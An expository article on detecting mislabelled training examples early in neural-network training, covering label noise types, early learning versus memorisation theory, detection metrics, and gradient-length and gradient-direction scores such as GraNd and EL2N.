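# Detecting mislabelled training examples early in training from gradients and parameter trajectories

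## Wrong labels, the course of training, and how detection is scored

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from a training set of labelled examples. Some of those labels are wrong, and mislabelled-example detection is the task of finding the examples whose label differs from their true class. One family of methods does this while the network is still learning. These methods use each example's gradient, which describes how that example would change the network, and the path that the network's parameters follow during training.

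Removing mislabelled examples can make a classifier much more accurate. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on a dataset with about 40% of its labels wrong, and it reached 72.1% accuracy on test images. Retraining without the examples that their detector flagged raised accuracy to 89.1%. Removing the same number of random examples raised it only to 73.0%.

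### How labels go wrong

Many labels come from crowds of paid annotators, who vary in care and expertise. Others are generated automatically. A program may collect pictures from the web and use the search term as the label, or experts may write rules that label every case at once, as in fraud detection, where the few available specialists need a long time to examine a single case by hand. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes all of these methods, each of which produces some wrong labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about 38% of the labels are wrong in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from the web. Carefully built datasets have fewer errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye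 and Mueller, 2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used datasets, with 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST and about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw.

An attacker can also change labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this "label flipping" as a simple form of data poisoning. An attacker may need to poison a large percentage of the examples to ruin a model's overall performance, but a handful can be enough to change its predictions on a few chosen inputs.

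An example's true class is not always clear. Some inputs fit two classes, so George and colleagues call a label wrong only if its true probability, given the input, falls below a sensible threshold. Nobody knows that probability in practice, so experiments usually treat the dataset's official label as the truth. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found pictures of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", so the experiment counts an annotator's answer of "man" as an error.

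The noise rate is the share of training examples that carry a wrong label. Two datasets with the same noise rate can still differ in where the wrong labels go:

- Symmetric noise spreads them evenly over all the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, each class keeps 60% of its labels and loses about 4.4% to each of the other nine.
- Asymmetric noise sends them mostly to one particular class, often a similar one, as when annotators call trucks automobiles. The standard artificial version is pair-flip noise, in which every class loses its labels to a single fixed partner.

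At 40% pair-flip noise, 40% of truck images have the same wrong label, whereas symmetric noise would spread the wrong labels across the nine other classes, leaving each with only a small share.

Papers define noise rates differently, so a published rate may not be the fraction of labels that are wrong. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random from all the classes. The draw sometimes returns the true class, so with ten classes and p = 40%, only 36% of the labels end up wrong.

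### A training run, step by step

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. For any setting of the parameters, the loss measures how badly the network's output fits the recorded label of an example: it is near zero when the network gives that label a high probability, and large when it gives the label a low one. Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew, and each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

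new parameters = old parameters − η × (average gradient over the examples)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, each step averages over a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set. An epoch is one pass over the training set, which takes 391 steps with 50,000 images and batches of 128. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training, and the parameter trajectory is the sequence of values the parameters take.

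The average in that formula hides the individual examples, and detection methods take it apart again. For a network that separates two classes, with labels y = 0 and y = 1, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, write the per-example gradient as

∇ℓ(x, y) = (f(x) − y) × ∇h(x)

Here h(x) is the network's raw output for the input x. The sigmoid function maps it to f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h(x))), a number between 0 and 1 used as the probability of class 1. The loss is −log f(x) when y = 1 and −log(1 − f(x)) when y = 0. Differentiating either expression with respect to h(x) gives f(x) − y, and the chain rule gives the other factor.

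The factor f(x) − y is the error, a number between −1 and 1, and is the only factor that depends on the label. The factor ∇h(x) describes how the raw output for this input would respond to a change in each parameter. It depends only on the input and the current parameters.

Suppose a picture's true class is 1 and the network already gives that class a probability of 0.9. If the recorded label is correct, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If the recorded label is wrong, the error is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so the gradient is nine times as long and points in the opposite direction. If training continues until the network has fitted the wrong label and the probability of class 1 has dropped to 0.02, the error is also 0.02, and the length of the gradient no longer reveals the wrong label. With more than two classes, the output and the label become lists with one entry per class, and the formula keeps the same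 form.

### Early learning and memorisation

In the example, we assumed that the network predicts the true class of a mislabelled picture. Researchers have known for about a decade that networks do this for part of a training run.

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after giving every image a random label. The networks still reached zero training error, but they did no better than guessing on test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. A network trained for long enough can therefore agree with its labels whether they are right or wrong, so its final predictions on the training set may be almost no help in finding the wrong ones.

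In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied how networks come to fit random labels. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and measured accuracy after each stage of training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training set became high, then declined as the networks fitted the random labels. They also trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real labels, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. Examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly when the labels were random. The researchers interpreted these results to mean that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones.

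These networks were small by present standards, but the same pattern also appears in larger ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, 2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, because the correctly labelled majority dominates the early steps. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels. These two phases are now known as early learning and memorisation.

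A training run has converged when further training hardly changes the loss, and by then an ordinary network has usually memorised its wrong labels. Detection has to happen before then, but after the network has learned most of the correct labels. Li and colleagues saved checkpoints of an image classifier after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs. In one setting, where 39.4% of the labels were wrong, the network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after epoch 2 and with 0.6% after epoch 40. The matching percentages at epoch 2 do not alone prove that the disagreements fell on the wrong labels. A checkpoint can also be too early. On CIFAR-100 with its official labels, the network disagreed with 8.8% of the labels after epoch 2 because it had not yet learned every class.

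Epoch numbers do not carry over from one set-up to another. Li and colleagues used networks already trained on ImageNet, which probably explains why two epochs were enough; a network that starts from random parameters is likely to need longer. The error on test images with correct labels can guide the choice of epoch. In the experiments of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, this error falls early in training, sometimes well below the noise rate, and later climbs again. However, someone with a real noisy dataset rarely has such a test set, because making one requires the manual checking that detection is meant to save.

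### Scoring a detector

A detection method gives every training example a detection score, which should be higher if the label is wrong. The method flags every example whose score is at or above a threshold. An invented case illustrates this with a training set of 1,000 examples, 200 of them wrongly labelled, and three possible thresholds for one set of scores.

| Threshold | Flagged | Wrong labels among them | Correct labels among them | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
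|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 110 | 100 | 10 | 91% | 50% | 1.25% |
| Medium | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% | 75% | 6.25% |
| Low | 240 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 80% | 10% |

Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong, which at the low threshold is 160 out of 240. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of the wrong labels that the method flags, here 160 out of 200. The false positive rate is the share of the correct labels that it flags, here 80 out of 800. Those 80 examples are a tenth of the correct labels but a third of everything flagged, and the gap widens when wrong labels are rarer. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a method that flagged nothing would be right about 800 of the 1,000 examples.

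The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The invented set contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs; if the wrong label scores higher in 147,200 of them, the AUC is 0.92. Random scores give 0.5. A high AUC means that the scores rank the labels well, but someone cleaning a dataset still has to choose a threshold.

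That decision is difficult when the noise rate is unknown, and counting the flags is an unreliable way to estimate it. Li and colleagues state that the flagged share equals the noise rate times recall, divided by precision. With a true noise rate of 20%, the flagged share is 24% at the low threshold (20% × 0.80 / 0.67) and 11% at the high threshold. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compare methods on equal terms by having each one flag exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels. This makes precision and recall equal, as in the medium row of the table. Their measure is the share of wrong labels missed, which is 25% in that row.

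### Where the true labels come from

All of these measures require knowing which labels are wrong, and this is not known for an ordinary dataset. When Northcutt and colleagues searched the CIFAR-10 test set, their method flagged 275 images, and human checkers confirmed that 54 were mislabelled, a precision of 20%. The method's recall was unknown because nobody had checked the other 9,725 images.

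Researchers get round the problem by starting from a dataset with trustworthy labels and deliberately flipping some of them. They then know exactly which labels are wrong and can choose the noise rate and type. The errors are less realistic, however, because random flips differ from the mistakes people make.

Wei and colleagues built CIFAR-10N by having three paid workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. All three workers agreed on 60% of the images. Comparing their answers with the official labels shows which are wrong. Labels chosen by majority vote have a noise rate of 9.0%, while those from single workers have rates of 17% to 18%. The "worst" version uses a wrong answer wherever at least one worker gave one, which raises the rate to 40.2%. No real labelling project would produce this version, although people made all the mistakes in it.

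These mistakes are less uniform than symmetric noise. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, and even within one class the errors depended on the picture. Wei and colleagues also made an artificial copy of the noise that kept the rates of confusion between classes but chose the affected images at random. A standard network trained on the copy of the "worst" labels scored 9 percentage points higher on the test set than one trained on the human labels. Networks also memorised the human errors more readily, presumably because people mislabel pictures that resemble the other class. Good detection results on symmetric noise alone are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that a method will find human errors.

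Official labels contain errors too, so even the "known" truth is approximate. The problem looks small for CIFAR-10. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the test labels with about 50 human votes per image and found that the most common vote contradicted the label for 0.8% of images. For ImageNet's validation images, one relabelling put the share of wrong labels at 11.1% and another at 15.7%, and the two agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the images. On data like that, some of a detector's apparent false positives will be real errors in the official labels.

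## What theory says about gradients from wrong labels

The gradient of a single example is the product of its error, f(x) − y, and its output gradient, ∇h(x). Only the error depends on the label. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin use this formula to explain why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Within each true class, the gradients of wrongly labelled examples point against those of correctly labelled examples, which outnumber them and so dominate the total gradient. The theory also predicts that this dominance shrinks as training goes on, which limits how long a detector can use it.

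### Why the gradients oppose each other

Two pictures of the digit 7 look much alike, so a parameter change that raises the output for one should usually raise it for the other. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin prove a version of this for untrained two-layer networks with infinitely many neurons in the middle layer. They treat each input as an arrow in the space of pixel values and compare the angle θ between two inputs with the angle φ between their output gradients. In a purely linear network the two angles are equal. In a network of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, the relation is

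cos φ = (1 − θ/π) × cos θ + (sin θ) / (2π)

Inputs 30° apart therefore have output gradients about 37° apart, and inputs 90° apart have output gradients about 81° apart. For inputs up to 90° apart, a smaller angle between the inputs always means a smaller angle between their output gradients. Networks with three and five layers of 512 neurons behaved much the same way.

The label affects the gradient through the error. An untrained two-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so the error is about −0.5 for an example labelled 1 and +0.5 for an example labelled 0. Among pictures whose true class is 1, the correctly labelled ones therefore have the gradient −0.5 × ∇h(x) and the mislabelled ones have +0.5 × ∇h(x). If the flips are random, both groups contain the same kinds of picture and have the same average output gradient, so their average loss gradients are equally long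 and point in exactly opposite directions. For two MNIST digits with 30% of the labels wrong, the measured angle between the two groups' average gradients was almost 180°. Detectors have to judge single examples, though, and these scatter around the averages, so the gradient of a mislabelled example only tends to point the opposite way.

### The lead of the correct labels

A training step uses the sum of all these gradients, so the size of each group matters. With a noise rate d, the correct group's gradient is (1 − d)/d times as long as the wrong group's. At d = 0.4, every 100 pictures of a class include 60 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The gradients from the 40 wrong labels cancel those from 40 of the correct ones, and the remaining 20 set the direction of the step. The step therefore has the same direction as it would if all 100 labels were correct, but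 is only a fifth as long.

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin express this in terms of α, the length of the wrong group's gradient divided by that of the correct group's. The wrong labels multiply the step by (1 − α)/(1 + α), which is one fifth when α = 2/3. They therefore slow early training without changing its direction. The multiplier is exact only at the start, when all errors have the same size, but the conclusion about direction requires only that the two gradients point in opposite directions. The same reasoning applies to small batches as long as most labels in a batch are correct.

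The lead of correct labels over wrong ones is larger with more classes. A ten-class network has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Each output works like a two-class classifier that separates, say, trucks from everything else. Before training, every probability is about 0.1. A truck labelled "truck" has an error of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 on the truck output, whereas a truck with any other label has an error of 0.1 on that output. Each correct label therefore pushes the truck output nine times as hard as each wrong one. At a noise rate of 40% there are also 1.5 times as many correct labels, so the ratio is 13.5. For C classes and a noise rate of d, it is about (C − 1)(1 − d)/d. A wrong label is also only partly wrong. A truck labelled "frog" has the wrong target on the truck and frog outputs, but the right target, zero, on the other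 eight.

### How the lead disappears

To extend the analysis beyond the first training step, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin assume that the wrong group's gradient stays opposed to the correct group's, and shorter, for some period. They justify this by pointing to very wide networks, whose output gradients hardly change during training. During the assumed period, the correct group's gradient determines the direction of each step, so every sufficiently small step lowers the loss on the correct labels and raises it on the wrong ones.

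They also prove that α grows at every step if the network is infinitely wide. The raw output of such a network is a linear function of its parameters, which makes the loss convex, or bowl-shaped, so its slope gets gentler on the way down and steeper on the way up. Training lowers the loss on the correct labels and raises it on the wrong labels, so the correct group's gradient shrinks while the wrong group's grows.

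A simplified case shows how far this can go. Suppose that a two-class network gives the true class the same probability q for every picture in it. The error has size 1 − q for a correct label and q for a wrong one, so the ratio between the two groups is

(1 − d)(1 − q) / (d × q)

When a share d = 0.4 of the labels are wrong, the combined gradient from the correct labels is 1.5 times that from the wrong labels if the network gives the true class a probability of q = 0.5. The two are equal at q = 0.6, and for other values of d they balance once q reaches 1 − d, the share of correct labels. Wrong labels can still be told apart at that point, because the error is 0.4 on a correct label and 0.6 on a wrong one, whereas the errors were equal at the start of training. With ten classes and symmetric noise, the network would give 0.6 to the true class and about 0.044 to each of the others, so the errors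 would be 0.4 and about 0.96. This difference between individual examples builds up because the correct labels have the larger combined gradient, and it starts to shrink after they lose that advantage.

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin tested the prediction on the MNIST digits 7 and 9 with 40% of the labels wrong, using a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The ratio between the two gradients started at about 1.5 and fell steadily to about 1, at or before the point where the test error was lowest. Over the same period, the network's error rate on the wrong labels rose from 50% towards 100%, because it was assigning almost every mislabelled picture to its true class. The network eventually fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones. The ratio also fell in experiments on all ten digits together and on CIFAR-10.

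*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a similar rise and fall in the alignment between an example's gradient and the network's weights. Alignment was more negative for mislabelled examples than for correctly labelled ones. The gap was clearest near epoch 50, around the best point to stop training, and closed as the network fitted the wrong labels.

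### How a network goes on to memorise

Opposing gradients explain why the network doesn't fit wrong labels at first, but not how it fits them later. If all pictures of a class had identical output gradients, no training step could move the output for one of them without moving the others equally, and the network would stay at the point where the gradients from correct and wrong labels balance. To memorise a wrong label, the network therefore has to use whatever distinguishes that picture from the others in its class.

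Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that both phases occur in a simple linear classifier. The inputs come from two clouds of random points, centred at +v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1. Because the classifier is linear, the gradient of its output with respect to its weights is the input itself, which doesn't change during training. Each label is replaced, with probability Δ, by the result of a coin flip. On average half of the replacements match the true label, so a share Δ/2 of the labels is wrong, which is always less than half. The proof assumes that the random spread in each dimension is small, and that the number of input dimensions p and the number of examples n both grow without limit, with p between (1 − Δ/2) × n and n.

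Under these conditions, with probability approaching 1, the training steps point largely along v for at least on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. By the end of this period, the classifier assigns more of the mislabelled examples to their true class than it did at the start. Meanwhile, its error relative to the given labels shrinks where those labels are correct and grows where they are wrong. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

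The proof also shows how memorisation arises. Initially all errors are similar in size, so the gradient follows the average example, which the correct majority determines. Once the classifier has lined up with v, the remaining gradient is perpendicular to v. A space with very many dimensions has enough perpendicular directions for the classifier to fit each wrong label separately. None of this requires depth or width. The theorem does not give the length of the early phase on a real dataset or the share of wrong labels that a detector would find.

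Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, describe the same process in terms of what examples have in common. The average gradient is strong in directions that many examples share and weak in directions specific to one example, so training moves mostly along the shared directions. They call gradients that reinforce each other coherent. Their toy dataset has four training examples for a linear model. Each example has one feature of its own, plus a feature common to all four that predicts the label. The average gradient is four times as large for the common feature's weight as for the weight of any individual feature.

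Flipping one of those four labels, from 1 to −1, produces both phases. With all weights starting at zero, the first step raises the common weight by η × (3 − 1)/4 = η/2 and lowers the mislabelled example's own weight by η/4. The output for that example is the sum of the two weights, so it rises by η/4, away from its recorded label. With further training, the example's own weight falls to −1.4 and the common weight settles at 0.4, so the output is −1 and the model has memorised the wrong label. The common weight is still positive, so the model would classify a new example correctly.

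Experiments on real networks are consistent with this account. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet after giving half the images random labels. The correctly labelled images had more coherent gradients, and the network learned them much sooner. In another experiment, they trained on one image at a time and found no significant difference in the number of steps needed between images that a network normally learns early and those it normally learns late. How fast a network learns an image therefore seems to depend on the other images in the training set as well as the image itself. This makes detection harder, because an unusual image with a correct label also has little in common with the rest.

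They also replaced half the ImageNet pictures with random noise and trained a network using, for each parameter, the median of the gradients from three small batches instead of the mean. The median suppresses weak directions, which only a few examples support. The network learned the real pictures but not the noise, and its training accuracy stayed below 50%; with the mean, it reached 100%. This is good evidence that weak directions cause memorisation, although the experiment corrupted the pictures, not the labels.

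### Asymmetric noise and human errors

All of these arguments require that, among examples of a given class, the correct label is more common than any other single label. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1. For pictures of one class, the softmax errors therefore produce a net push on each output proportional to s − 0.1, where s is the share of those pictures that carry the corresponding label. The table applies this to pictures of trucks at a noise rate of 40%. Under pair-flip noise, all the mislabelled trucks have the label "automobile".

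| Output | Symmetric noise | Pair-flip noise |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Automobile | −0.06 | +0.30 |
| Each of the other eight | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Under symmetric noise, training raises only the truck output for these truck pictures. Pair-flip noise also raises the automobile output, more than half as fast, because the wrong labels reinforce each other. Correctly labelled automobiles probably add to this, since they look like trucks. The truck output is still higher, but by 0.20 instead of 0.56, so the network separates correct labels from wrong ones less clearly and has less time to do so.

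When more than half the trucks are labelled "automobile", the network learns the wrong label first, and a detector based on early learning would flag the correctly labelled trucks. Symmetric noise causes this only when each wrong label is as common as the true one, which for C classes happens at a noise rate of 1 − 1/C, or 90% with ten classes. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives the same two limits for a different result, that label noise below 1 − 1/C (symmetric) or 1/2 (asymmetric) does not change which classifier is best under certain robust loss functions. Which label the network learns first depends on the noise within each class, so a dataset with an overall noise rate of 10% can still cause this problem if one class's labels are mostly wrong.

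Asymmetric noise also makes it harder to choose the right checkpoint. Without trustworthy labels, a user can only measure held-out accuracy against noisy ones. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that uniform symmetric noise is the only kind that guarantees the best model on noisy labels is also the best on correct labels. In one example, the noisy labels were used to choose the depth of a decision tree, and 42% of them had pairwise errors. The depth with the highest accuracy on these labels had an accuracy on correct labels 18% below the best available. The same difficulty should affect neural networks, because it comes from the labels.

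Human mistakes also break the assumption that wrong labels fall on random members of a class. Annotators are more likely to call a truck an automobile if it looks like one. Its output gradient then resembles those of real automobiles, so its loss gradient points less against those of the other trucks and more in line with those of correctly labelled automobiles. The network can therefore fit such a label early, which is consistent with the earlier finding that networks memorise human errors more readily than random ones.

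However, the mechanism does not fail entirely on human labelling errors. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains early learning through coherent gradients and tests the explanation on the "worst" human labels of CIFAR-10N. On average, early training favoured the true class for both correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Images that most resemble another class could still be exceptions.

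### Networks whose features change

In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little that the output gradients stay nearly fixed, which is known as lazy training. Practical networks instead learn features, meaning they change what they respond to in the input. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier theory, including that of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, for leaving out feature learning. They prove a two-stage result for a two-layer convolutional network that learns features.

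In this setting, each input has two parts: a signal that depends on the true class, and random background that is unique to the example. The probability of a label flip may differ between the two classes, but must be below one half for both. At the end of the early stage, the network assigns every example to its true class, even the mislabelled ones. An undecided network has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so every correct label now has a loss at or below that value and every wrong label has a loss at or above it. A detector with that threshold would make no mistakes. With more training, the network's response to the background outgrows its response to the signal for a fixed share of the mislabelled examples, and the network memorises them.

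Perfect separation requires the background to have more dimensions than roughly the square of the number of training examples. For 50,000 images, that would be 2.5 billion values per image, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The proof also covers only random flips, and nobody can compute when the early stage ends for a real dataset. The two stages seem to depend less on these conditions. The researchers trained a standard deep network on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped, then rose gradually to 100%. Maps of the pixels behind each prediction showed wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but scattered background at epochs 81 and 121.

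If features can change, the two groups of gradients need not stay opposed. Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, measured both groups throughout training, using a small network and 4,000 MNIST digits:

| Epochs | Relation between the two gradients | Effect on the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Opposed, correct group much stronger | Falls for correct labels, rises slightly for wrong ones |
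| 10–70 | Almost exactly opposed, about equally strong | Both roughly flat |
| 70–200 | Aligned, about equally strong | Both fall |

The first 70 epochs match the theory of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin well, including the balance between the groups. After that, training moved the network in a direction that improved its fit to both correct and wrong labels, which does not fit their assumption of fixed opposition. A detector that looks for gradients pointing against the majority would find none at that stage. The losses of individual examples were furthest apart between epochs 10 and 70, after the correct group had lost its lead, as the simplified two-class calculation suggests. The period for detection was therefore long in this experiment, but it began only after the fast early progress had ended.

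The time before a network starts fitting wrong labels may depend on the network's size. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies networks with m hidden neurons and measures time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If the output weights start small, the network learns the useful features in a time that does not depend on m. It begins to overfit only after a time proportional to m, and then gradually loses those features. A network twice as wide should therefore take about twice as long to start fitting noise. If the weights start large, this delay disappears. The calculation relies on an approximation from statistical physics, and its noise consists of random errors added to numerical targets, so its application to flipped labels is plausible but unproven.

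Recent work also casts doubt on a common way of finding the end of the early phase. Han and colleagues recommend the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, on the assumption that accuracy falls once a network memorises wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 while a fifth of the training set consisted of automobiles with random labels. In smaller and shallower networks, the test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as expected. In larger and deeper networks it hardly rose, and they reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label. The pattern was the same when the randomly labelled images were cats and dogs.

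They also proved that this can happen in kernel methods, which compare inputs through a fixed measure of similarity. One part of this measure lets the model learn the shared rule, and another lets it fit individual exceptions. Depending on the balance between the two, the test error either reaches its minimum partway through training or keeps falling until the model has fitted all its labels. The toy example with four training points is similar, since memorising one wrong label left the common weight with the right sign. In a large modern network, the checkpoint with the best test accuracy may therefore come too late for detection, after the wrong labels have stopped standing out.

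### Wrong labels that come first

Networks usually learn correct labels before wrong ones, but this order can reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with some answers replaced by random ones. Each step used the full training set. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones, and the gap was larger at lower noise rates.

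The explanation again lies in the two groups' gradients, g_c for correct labels and g_w for wrong ones. A small step lowers the total loss on the wrong labels by approximately

η × (g_w · g_w + g_w · g_c)

If g_w is shorter than g_c and points in exactly the opposite direction, the negative second term outweighs the first, and the loss on the wrong labels rises. Liu and Lu found that the two gradients conflicted only partly. The first term was larger, so the loss on the wrong labels fell, and per example it fell faster than the loss on the correct ones. This probably happens with modular addition because similar inputs do not share a class. For example, 5 + 9 and 5 + 10 share a number but have different answers. The derivation of opposing gradients assumes that similar inputs mostly share a class.

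Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, but their evidence is weak. With 20% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.8% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one epoch. This could happen without any memorisation. If the network also chose the true class for only 2.9% of the mislabelled pictures, each of its other predictions would have a one in nine chance of matching a random wrong label, so it would match 10.8% of the wrong labels overall. After the second epoch, it matched 48% of the correct labels and 5.7% of the wrong ones. Small batches, which most image classifiers use, weaken the effect further, because successive batches contain different wrong labels and a step that helps fit those in one batch seldom helps fit those in the next.

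## Experiments on the size and direction of single-example gradients

Researchers have used both the length and the direction of a single example's gradient to look for wrong labels. The length depends largely on how badly the network fits the recorded label. It is large for most wrong labels during early learning, but also for correct labels that the network has not learned yet. The direction indicates whether training on that example would help or harm the fit to other examples.

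### Gradient length: GraNd and EL2N

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced two scores that measure length. The scores are now mostly of historical interest as detectors, and their main purpose was to shrink training sets by removing examples that a network could do without. GraNd, short for gradient norm, is the expected length of an example's gradient at a given moment in training:

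GraNd(x, y) = average of ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖ over several training runs

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Paul and colleagues averaged the gradient lengths over ten runs with different random starting parameters, because early lengths from a single run did not identify the important examples well.

A bound justifies the score. Leaving one example out of a training step changes the rate of loss decrease on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the omitted gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore has little influence on the others. A long gradient doesn't guarantee much influence, because other gradients can cancel it.

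EL2N, the error L2 norm, uses only the network's output. Let p be the list of class probabilities and y a list with 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class. EL2N is the length ‖p − y‖, again averaged over runs. To see how it approximates GraNd, write the gradient as a sum with one term per class:

∇ℓ(x, y) = (p₁ − y₁) × ∇h₁(x) + … + (p_C − y_C) × ∇h_C(x)

If the output gradients ∇h₁(x), …, ∇h_C(x) are perpendicular and all have length s, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖ = s × ‖p − y‖. If s is also similar for all examples, ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖ and ‖p − y‖ rank the examples in the same order. In Paul and colleagues' experiments, the approximation became accurate after a few epochs.

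The length of an example's gradient cannot reveal a wrong label before training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, shows this for a linear classifier, where the length is exactly ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖. An untrained ten-class model gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so ‖p − y‖ is about 0.95 whichever label the example has, and the gradient's length depends only on the size of the input values.

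The 2021 paper reported that GraNd worked even on untrained networks. Kirsch could not reproduce this on CIFAR-10 and traced the result to a software bug that loaded the latest checkpoint when the code requested the one from step 0, so the supposedly untrained networks had finished training. In Kirsch's experiments, GraNd before training closely followed the norm of the input and was no better than chance for choosing which images to remove. GraNd at epoch 20 of 200 ranked images much as EL2N did and worked about as well. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

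### Hard examples also have long gradients

Paul and colleagues removed the half of CIFAR-10's training images with the lowest EL2N scores without lowering test accuracy. To test whether the highest-scoring images were the most valuable, they ranked the training images by EL2N at epoch 10 and trained a ResNet-18 on a window covering 40% of the ranking. As they moved the window towards higher scores, test accuracy rose, then dropped when the window included the very highest. The best window left out the roughly 500 highest-scoring images. When they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, the best window left out more of the top-ranked images.

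This suggests that wrong labels collect near the top of the ranking, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the retrained network's accuracy, not the share of wrong labels found. With the official labels, the top of the ranking included label errors, but also images with odd camera angles, unusual backgrounds or untypical members of a class.

Length cannot separate these cases. Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "automobile" and 0.1 for "truck", and the recorded label is "truck". The error is 0.9 on one output and −0.9 on the other, so EL2N is 1.27. An undecided ten-class network scores 0.95 and the maximum is 1.41, so EL2N does distinguish a confident prediction that contradicts the label from uncertainty. But the score is the same whether the picture shows an automobile with a wrong label or an unusual truck that the network has misclassified.

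Discarding the hard correct examples removes rare exceptions, which supply the last few percentage points of accuracy in the best classifiers and may carry most of the information about small subgroups. George and colleagues explain that when a dataset has only a few examples of some kind and their labels disagree, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether an example is a rare exception or an error.

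Paul and colleagues found one possible difference between hard and mislabelled examples. They measured how fast the relations between examples' output gradients changed from one epoch to the next. The change was generally faster for groups of images with higher EL2N scores, but with 10% of the labels randomised, its rate dropped sharply for the groups with the very highest scores. They suggest that the network was adapting to the hard images but not to those too difficult to learn, perhaps because their labels were wrong. If this hypothesis is correct, the rate of change would be useful for telling hard examples from mislabelled ones.

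### A case where direction succeeds and length fails

Direction can separate some examples that length confuses. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which divides the product of two gradients by both their lengths:

cos(g, c) = (g · c) / (‖g‖ × ‖c‖)

The vector g is the gradient of the example under test, and c is the summed gradient of a separate batch. The cosine between them is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Averaging the batch's gradients instead of summing them would not change the cosine.

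Imagine a network with only two parameters and a comparison batch whose gradients add up to c = (4, 3).

| Example | Gradient g | Length | Cosine with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct label | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.96 |
| Hard correct label | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.60 |
| Wrong label | (−2, 0) | 2 | −0.80 |

Any length threshold low enough to flag the mislabelled example also flags the hard, correctly labelled one. A cosine threshold of zero flags only the mislabelled example. This is because a small step on the hard example lowers the comparison batch's total loss by about η × 9, where η is the learning rate and 9 is the dot product g · c, while a small step on the mislabelled example raises it by about η × 8.

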